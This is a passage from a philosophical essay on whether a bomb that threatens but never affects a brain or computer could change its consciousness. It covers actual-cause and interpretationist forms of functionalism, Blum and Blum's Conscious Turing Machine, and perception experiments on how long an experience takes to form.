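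With two people, we can say who has stopped being in pain, but nothing in the single computer corresponds to the missing 0.7. Even so, the proposal creates a problem for one argument that the bystander is conscious. If someone turned a dial that raised the bomb's chance of exploding from zero to 90% per millisecond, the bystander's brain would go through the same states as if the dial hadn't moved. Chalmers's argument about the surgeon and the chips would then apply to her, since she couldn't notice any change in the quality of her experience. The commentary on Shiller says that arguments like this support the bystander's consciousness, even though functionalists usually rely on them. But if only the quantity of her experience fell, there would be no change in quality for her to fail to notice. Bostrom makes the same point against Chalmers's original argument.

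### Actual causes

All the answers so far try to show that the bystander still has the right dispositions or probabilities. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* suggests that functionalists could stop requiring them. Consciousness might depend only on the causal relations that actually hold between a system's states. The bomb never causes anything in the bystander's brain, so on this view it can't affect whether the bystander is conscious. The commentary points out that pain could still tend to make people avoid whatever hurts, as we commonly think, without consisting in that tendency.

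Shiller anticipated this reply. He thinks functionalists have to accept that removing unused structures might end consciousness, because otherwise their view would have absurd consequences. He is referring to Chalmers's use of counterfactuals to avoid the conclusion that rocks and walls run programs. The commentary answers that counterfactuals may not be the only way to avoid it, since the actual causes and effects inside a laptop running Microsoft Word differ in countless ways from those inside a wall.

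A case in Shiller's 2023 paper supports this answer. Somebody covers an enormous wall with frozen human brains, one for every state a brain can be in. Whenever an input arrives, a computer finds the brain whose state would come next and moves an arrow to it. A different input would have sent the arrow to a different brain, so the counterfactuals are right, yet the wall doesn't seem conscious. On a theory based on actual causes, the simple explanation is that the frozen brains do nothing to one another. Shiller considers a different explanation, that a system's parts shouldn't change location depending on the state of its other parts.

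The theory would have a problem if the bomb also interfered with actual causes. On one common view, a cause makes its effect more likely. In an ordinary brain, a signal from one neuron might raise the chance that the next will fire from almost zero to 95%. If a nearby bomb had a 90% chance of exploding first, the signal would raise the chance to only about 10%. That is still a large increase, so if the next neuron fires, we can say the signal caused it.

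Counting experiences is a harder problem for the theory. Bostrom imagines turning a conscious computer into two by sliding a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of each wire and component, then moving the halves apart. He argues that if one computer in pain becomes two, there is twice as much pain, because otherwise copying a brain in agony would do no harm. The doubling can't happen when the halves are separated, because by then they already work independently, so it must happen when the insulation is inserted. But no current was flowing across the middle of the wires, so the insulation changes only what would have happened if one side had been blocked.

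If only actual causes matter, the insulation can't create a second experience. The theorist could say that there were two experiences all along, but then we could imagine dividing the wires as often as we liked and find more. A better view may be that actual causes determine what an experience is like, and counterfactuals help determine how many systems are having it. On that view, the bomb wouldn't change the bystander's experience, since it doesn't divide her brain in two.

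### The interpretation that makes most sense of her

The commentary also defends a different version of functionalism, called interpretationism. There are many ways to assign experiences to someone based on her functional states. Some of these interpretations are simpler than others, and some make her look more rational. According to interpretationism, she has the experiences assigned by the interpretation that best balances simplicity and rationality.

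One reason to believe interpretationism is that it explains why our experiences fit our behaviour so well. People in pain usually try to get away from what is hurting them. If pain were just a by-product of certain brain states, it could just as easily have accompanied the states that make us reach for food. Interpretationism rules out an interpretation on which people seek out agony, because it would make them irrational.

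The theory gives the expected answer for the bystander. If she doesn't know about the bomb, she behaves as anyone else would, and on the best interpretation she has the usual experiences. If she finds out about it and runs, supposing that she is afraid makes sense of her running.

*On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* admits that some experiences don't seem to make us any more or less rational. Someone who sees one shade of blue is usually no more rational than someone who sees a slightly different shade. A person whose colours were all swapped might be just as rational as we are, so the theory doesn't explain why we have our colours rather than hers. It suggests that chance might select among equally good interpretations, though it says this would fit better with a theory on which experience is something additional to the physical world.

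Interpretationists also have to decide which facts an interpretation must respect. If it only had to make sense of behaviour, Block's lookup table would be a sensible conversationalist with a rich mental life. If it also has to respect all of a system's dispositions, we need to know whether the bystander still has hers. The theory gives the right result most easily if only the actual processes in her brain count, but then it shares the problems of the view based on actual causes.

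### How much the case tells against functionalism

All of this assumes that the bystander is conscious. The commentary warns against relying on feeling alone here, because many people also feel that three pounds of cells couldn't be conscious. It relies instead on evidence from ordinary life. Driving, sport and combat all change the chances of what will happen next in someone's brain, and people afterwards remember having been conscious.

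This evidence supports the verdict, but it comes from much smaller risks. Suppose a soldier spends an hour in a battle that kills half the soldiers in it. His risk of dying in any one millisecond is about one in five million. We have no reports from people who survived a 90% risk every millisecond, and we never will. We have to assume that a danger that makes no difference at one in five million also makes none at 90%. That is reasonable, since in both cases the danger has done nothing to the brain.

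The commentary is more cautious about the bombs in the synapses. Brains differ from person to person and change over a lifetime without loss of consciousness, which suggests that experience isn't very sensitive to internal probabilities. But nobody has had internal probabilities anything like these, so we should be less confident here than about the bomb in the room.

The problem also affects theories that aren't purely functionalist. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious may add that the tissue has to be organised in a certain way, and the bomb threatens that organisation just as much. Other theories refer explicitly to dispositions. Bartlett mentions Peter Carruthers's view that an experience is conscious because it is disposed to cause a thought about itself, and Michael Tye's view that experiences must be poised to affect beliefs and desires. A supporter of either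 view has to explain how the bystander's experience can be poised to do anything when the explosion will probably kill her first. The problem is smaller for recurrent processing theory, which refers to signals that actually travel back through the brain.

According to the commentary, the case counts against computational functionalism but not against functionalism in general. Whether a system runs a program depends partly on how it would have responded to inputs it never received. If these unused dispositions don't affect consciousness, running the right program can't be what makes a system conscious. Functionalists who rely on actual causes, or on the best interpretation of a system, don't face this problem.

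A computational functionalist can accept that the bystander is conscious and deny that she has lost any of the relevant dispositions. On Lewis's definition, she keeps them because her brain would still respond correctly to other inputs if it kept its structure, so it runs the same program as before the bomb arrived. This reply works well for the bomb in the room and the timed bomb. It works less well for a brain with explosive chemicals in its synapses, because the danger there comes from the structure that the definition holds fixed. Computational functionalists could follow Bostrom and say that such a brain runs the program only to some degree. They could instead say that its actual transitions are enough, but then they would need another way to deny that rocks run programs.

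## Time limits short enough to prevent an experience

Suppose the bomb is timed to go off after ten steps, before the program can produce an experience. The computer without a bomb keeps running and becomes conscious, but the computer wired to the bomb never does.

The best case for saying that a finite limit can matter to consciousness is a limit too short to allow any experience. Let *m* be the smallest number of steps in which the program can produce an experience. If N is less than *m*, the bomb prevents every experience the wired computer would otherwise have had. If N is far greater than *m*, the computer has many experiences first, and the bomb prevents only the later ones.

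Whether an hour is long enough for an experience depends on the program. Suppose the program simulates a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and about a thousand connections for each, and updates every connection once per simulated millisecond. If each update takes one step, our computer, which takes 3.6 trillion steps in an hour, would need about a day to simulate one millisecond of brain activity. The bomb would destroy the computer long before it had simulated even a brief sensation. So when we supposed that a computer with an hour to run could be conscious, we were assuming a program that needed far fewer steps or a much faster machine.

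### A machine that becomes aware at tick 24

The computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, describe a machine for which we can calculate *m*. Their Conscious Turing Machine is not a Turing machine in the usual sense, and it has a finite lifetime by definition. Its clock ticks about ten times a second, and it dies after about 10^10 ticks, or some 32 years. (What Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls "mortal computation" is computation that depends on particular hardware, not computation with a short life.)

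The machine has more than ten million processors, which work unconsciously. At every tick, each processor enters a small packet of information in a knockout competition. The competition has about 23 rounds, one per tick, and the winning packet goes into a short-term memory that holds only one. At the next tick, the machine broadcasts the packet to all the processors. Blum and Blum define conscious awareness as the moment when the processors receive the broadcast, so the machine first becomes aware of something at about tick 24, or 2.4 seconds after it starts.

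A new competition starts at every tick, so from tick 24 on, a new moment of awareness occurs every tenth of a second. A machine that stops after N ticks will have N − 23 moments, or none if N is 23 or less. A limit of 24 ticks allows one, a limit of 100 allows 77, and a limit of an hour allows 35,977. The minimum is exact, but it depends on how the engineers arrange the competition. If ten packets compete in each match instead of two, the delay before the first moment falls to about 0.7 seconds.

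Blum and Blum accept that their definition doesn't prove the machine is conscious in the ordinary sense. They think the *feeling* of consciousness also requires, among other things, a processor that models the world and labels the machine as conscious. The machine then has to broadcast that label. If the processor applies the label in response to an earlier broadcast, the label needs another 24 ticks to get through its own competition. A machine with a limit of 30 ticks could therefore be aware of something by their definition without feeling conscious.

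The machine's lifetime also affects its design, because each processor needs enough memory to store a small multiple of the total number of packets broadcast in that lifetime. A machine built to last an hour could have much smaller memories than one built to last 32 years. But adding a bomb to the 32-year machine wouldn't shrink its memories, and the extra storage would still be blank at the end of the first hour.

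### Stimuli that change an earlier experience

We can't measure *m* in a computer without knowing which computers are conscious. But we have some evidence about people, mainly from experiments in which a later stimulus changes how they experience an earlier one.

*Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) discusses two famous examples. In one, an illusion called colour phi, a red spot flashes on a screen, and 200 milliseconds later a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see a single spot that moves across the screen and abruptly turns green halfway. But the brain has no information about where the spot should go, or what colour it should turn, until the green spot has appeared.

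The other example is the "cutaneous rabbit". Experimenters tap someone's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. The person feels the taps move up the arm in even hops, as if a small animal were running along it, and already feels the second tap beyond the wrist. If the experimenters stop after the fifth tap, the person feels all five at the wrist. So where people feel the second tap depends on whether a tap near the elbow follows at least 200 milliseconds later.

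The brain can also combine two stimuli into one. If a red disc appears for 20 milliseconds and a green disc replaces it for another 20, people see one yellow disc. *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Scharnowski et al., 2009) investigated how long this combining takes. The experimenters showed people a vertical line whose lower half was shifted slightly to the left or right of its upper half, then a line with the opposite shift. The two lines lasted 60 milliseconds altogether, and people experienced only one line. The experimenters adjusted the shifts until people reported each direction equally often, then applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head.

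An early pulse made people more likely to report the second line's direction, and a late pulse made them more likely to report the first line's. The pulses still had an effect long after both lines had gone. Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, put the latest effective pulse at 370 milliseconds after the first line appeared. *Invisibility and interpretation* gives 420 milliseconds as the earliest time people could have become conscious of the result.

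*Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019) found a similar delay without magnetic pulses. Participants saw a vertical line followed by pairs of lines further and further to each side, which looks like two streams of lines spreading outwards. If the first line has a shift in it, the later lines seem shifted the same way, even though they are straight. If one of the later lines has the opposite shift, the two shifts cancel out.

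The experimenters then told people about the later shift and asked them to report only the first. Nobody could when the later shift came after 290 milliseconds, but about half could when it came after 450 milliseconds. A shift at 330 milliseconds combined with one at the start but not with one at 490 milliseconds, which was much closer in time, so closeness alone didn't determine which shifts combined. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the brain combines information within separate windows of time, and that the first window opens when the first line appears.

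### What the delay measures

*Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) explains such results by proposing that experience comes in separate episodes, or percepts. The brain first analyses a scene unconsciously, for up to 400 milliseconds. When the analysis settles into a stable state, all its results become conscious together. The brain labels a green line shown for 50 milliseconds as having lasted that long, much as it labels the line as green, but the line doesn't cause 50 milliseconds of experience. The paper compares this to a digital watch, which constantly counts the vibrations of a crystal but changes its display only once a minute.

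They treat 400 milliseconds as a lower limit on how long a percept lasts in the experiment with magnetic pulses, but the experiment doesn't directly measure how long an experience lasts. On their model, a percept might last until the next one replaces it, or it might last only an instant, with no experience before the next one. A bomb that goes off after 399 milliseconds prevents the whole experience if the 400 milliseconds are unconscious preparation, but only the end of it if the experience builds up gradually during that time.

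These experiments show that the brain can take several hundred milliseconds to determine which way a line seems to shift, but people might experience something much sooner. On recurrent processing theory, for example, signals returning from higher visual areas produce an experience about 100 to 150 milliseconds after a stimulus. A supporter of the theory could say that people experience the first shift by itself, but that the combined result replaces it before they can report it.

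Michel and Doerig think this reply would undermine the theory's own evidence. The people in these experiments look straight at the lines, pay attention and know what to look for, yet they can't report the first shift. If they experience it anyway, we can no longer trust similar failures to report in other experiments as evidence that people experienced nothing, and those failures are a large part of the evidence that experience needs signals to travel back through the brain. This is a good argument against using the reply to defend that theory, though it doesn't rule out brief experiences that nobody remembers.

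Recordings of brain activity haven't settled the matter either. For *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (2026), Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people watching streams of lines. About 200 milliseconds after a shifted line appeared, activity near the back of the head carried information about when it had appeared, which the people couldn't tell. A different pattern, nearer the top of the head, emerged at roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds and matched the shift that people reported. Menétrey and colleagues acknowledge that the later pattern may reflect a decision about what to report, and that the recordings don't show exactly when the experience happened.

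### Whether the minimum is sharp

There may be no single minimum even for human vision. *What Happens in a Moment* (Elliott and Giersch, 2016) describes an older idea of a "psychological moment" of only 50 to 60 milliseconds, within which the brain supposedly treats all events as simultaneous. According to *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, the time needed to combine stimuli depends on how much processing the brain has to do. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* presents a model in which that time depends on how long a series of noticeable stimuli continues.

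Some experiences need longer than others. In an example from Herzog and colleagues, we can't tell whether a sentence is about an animal or a computer mouse until we hear whether the mouse was dead or broken. A bomb could therefore leave someone enough time to see a flash but not to understand a sentence. Since we defined *m* as the smallest number of steps for any experience, it should be the number the quickest experience needs.

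Suppose *m* is exactly 400 million steps. A bomb set for step 400 million allows some experience, but a bomb set for one step earlier prevents all of it. A single step could make this difference if experience depends on an event that happens at a definite step, such as a broadcast in the Blums' machine, just as the last digit of a combination can determine whether a safe opens.

If experience instead depends on a gradual process, *m* may be vague. For some values of N, there would then be no fact about whether the wired computer was ever conscious. This is harder to accept than a vague boundary between being bald and having hair, because it seems that there must either be something it is like to be the computer or not. One alternative is Bostrom's suggestion that the quantity of experience can be a fraction. Even if *m* is vague, not every limit is a borderline case. If a program needs somewhere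 between a tenth of a second and half a second to produce an experience, an hour is definitely enough.

### Dennett's doubt about the exact moment

Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that on very short timescales there may be no fact about exactly when someone has an experience. They compare two explanations of colour phi. On the "Stalinesque" explanation, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain delays the red spot until the green one has arrived, invents the movement between them, and only then produces an experience. On the "Orwellian" explanation, named after the rewriting of history in *1984*, the person experiences two stationary spots, and the brain then immediately replaces the memory with a false one of a moving spot.

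We might test which is right by asking people to press a button as soon as they see red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect people to press it equally quickly whether or not a green spot follows, which would mean they start to respond before the brain has identified the green spot. An Orwellian would say that they must have been conscious of the red spot when they pressed the button, while a Stalinesque theorist would say that they pressed it unconsciously and experienced the spot later. Asking them wouldn't settle the question, because their memories would be the same on either explanation.

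Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the two explanations differ only in words. Different parts of the brain identify colours, shapes and movements at different times, and no single place receives all the results. They think the disagreement seems real because we imagine such a place, where an inner audience experiences the information when it arrives. The brain can also process events in a different order from the one in which they seem to happen. Before the telegraph, an official in Calcutta might hear about a battle before an earlier peace treaty, but he could tell from the dates on the letters which came first.

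The two explanations seem to differ in more than wording once we add a bomb. Suppose it kills someone 100 milliseconds after the red spot appears and before the green spot does. On the Orwellian explanation, she may have seen the red spot before she died, but on the Stalinesque explanation, she never saw it. We could similarly ask whether someone who touches a hot stove just before the explosion feels pain.

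Dennett and Kinsbourne could answer that there is no fact about this either. They would say that parts of her brain had detected the heat, other parts had not yet responded, and there is nothing more to know. This is consistent, but it's much harder to believe about pain than about the colour of a spot. It also doesn't follow from the experiments alone, because two explanations could differ about something real that nobody can detect. If they are right, *m* can't be exact, because the first experience has no exact beginning.

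### The last half-second before the explosion

The argument that the bomb makes no difference assumed that experience never depends on what happens later. Colour phi suggests that this may be slightly wrong. Suppose that both computers run a program with vision like ours, and that a red spot appears to both of them 100 milliseconds before the bomb is due to go off. A green spot appears 200 milliseconds after the red one, so only the plain computer sees it. Whether the two differ before the explosion depends on when the experience happens:

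| When the experience happens | Wired computer's last 100 milliseconds | Plain computer's same 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| After a delay | No experience of the spot yet | No experience of the spot yet |
| Straight away, but the memory changes later | Stationary red spot | Stationary red spot |
| Over the whole period, as a single unit | No completed experience of the spot | Part of an experience of a spot that moves and turns green |

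The original premise holds in the first two rows but not in the third. If an experience is a single unit that takes 400 milliseconds, its first 100 milliseconds count as part of an experience only if the rest follows. The two computers could then differ in consciousness before the bomb goes off, even though they are in exactly the same states.

Later steps might help determine whether earlier ones were part of an experience, without changing the earlier steps themselves. Similarly, whether a goal wins a football match depends on the rest of the match, but nothing later changes the path of the ball. If later steps matter in this way, the two computers could differ from the first step when N is less than *m*, because the plain computer's first steps would belong to an experience that the wired computer never completes.

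We can correct the premise by allowing for a short delay. Let *w* be the largest number of later steps that can help determine what a system is experiencing now. The corrected premise is that what a system experiences during a stretch depends only on what happens in it up to *w* steps after the stretch ends. So the two computers have the same experiences during every stretch that ends by step N − *w*. If *w* corresponds to 450 milliseconds and the bomb goes off after an hour, they have the same experiences for at least the first 59 minutes and 59.55 seconds.

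The correction also allows for Dennett's doubt. If there is no exact fact about what either computer experiences in the last half-second, there is no exact fact about whether their experiences differ then, but this doesn't affect the rest of the hour.

The argument requires *w* to have a limit, and there is little reason to doubt that it does. Dennett and Kinsbourne themselves imagine a surgeon who, on Monday, gives you a false memory of a woman in a hat at Sunday's party. They say we would all agree that you didn't experience her on Sunday, however vividly you remember her afterwards. Understanding a long sentence may take several seconds, so *w* could be larger for some experiences than for others, but it would still be tiny compared with an hour.

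### A countdown the program can read

A time limit can also change the program's behavior long before the explosion if an engineer connects the bomb's clock to the wired computer as an input. The program might panic, or skip a long calculation it has no time to finish. If that calculation would have produced an experience, the countdown prevents the experience even though the computer had enough time to begin it.

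In this case the two computers go through different states, so the argument that they have the same experiences doesn't apply. But the difference comes from the clock reading, not the explosive. Suppose the engineer connected an identical countdown to the plain computer, whose canister contains only sand. Until the countdown reached zero, that computer would panic or skip the calculation in the same way, just as a convincing fake bomb frightens a person as much as a real one.

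The Blums' machine records the time in every packet of information, so its processors always have access to the machine's age. If one of them also had the total lifetime, it could calculate the time left and enter this in the competition. If that packet won, the machine would become aware that it was going to die. But access to the time doesn't have to affect anything else. In Blum and Blum's examples, a packet's chance of winning depends on numbers representing its importance and mood, not on its time stamp.

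### A shorter life

Even when a limit doesn't affect any particular experience, it reduces the total amount of experience. By the Blums' definition, a machine that runs for an hour has 35,977 moments of awareness, and one that runs for two hours has 71,977. If the experiences are pleasant, an engineer who cares about the machine has a reason to set the timer for two hours instead of one, even if she doesn't think the longer limit makes any moment in the first hour more conscious.
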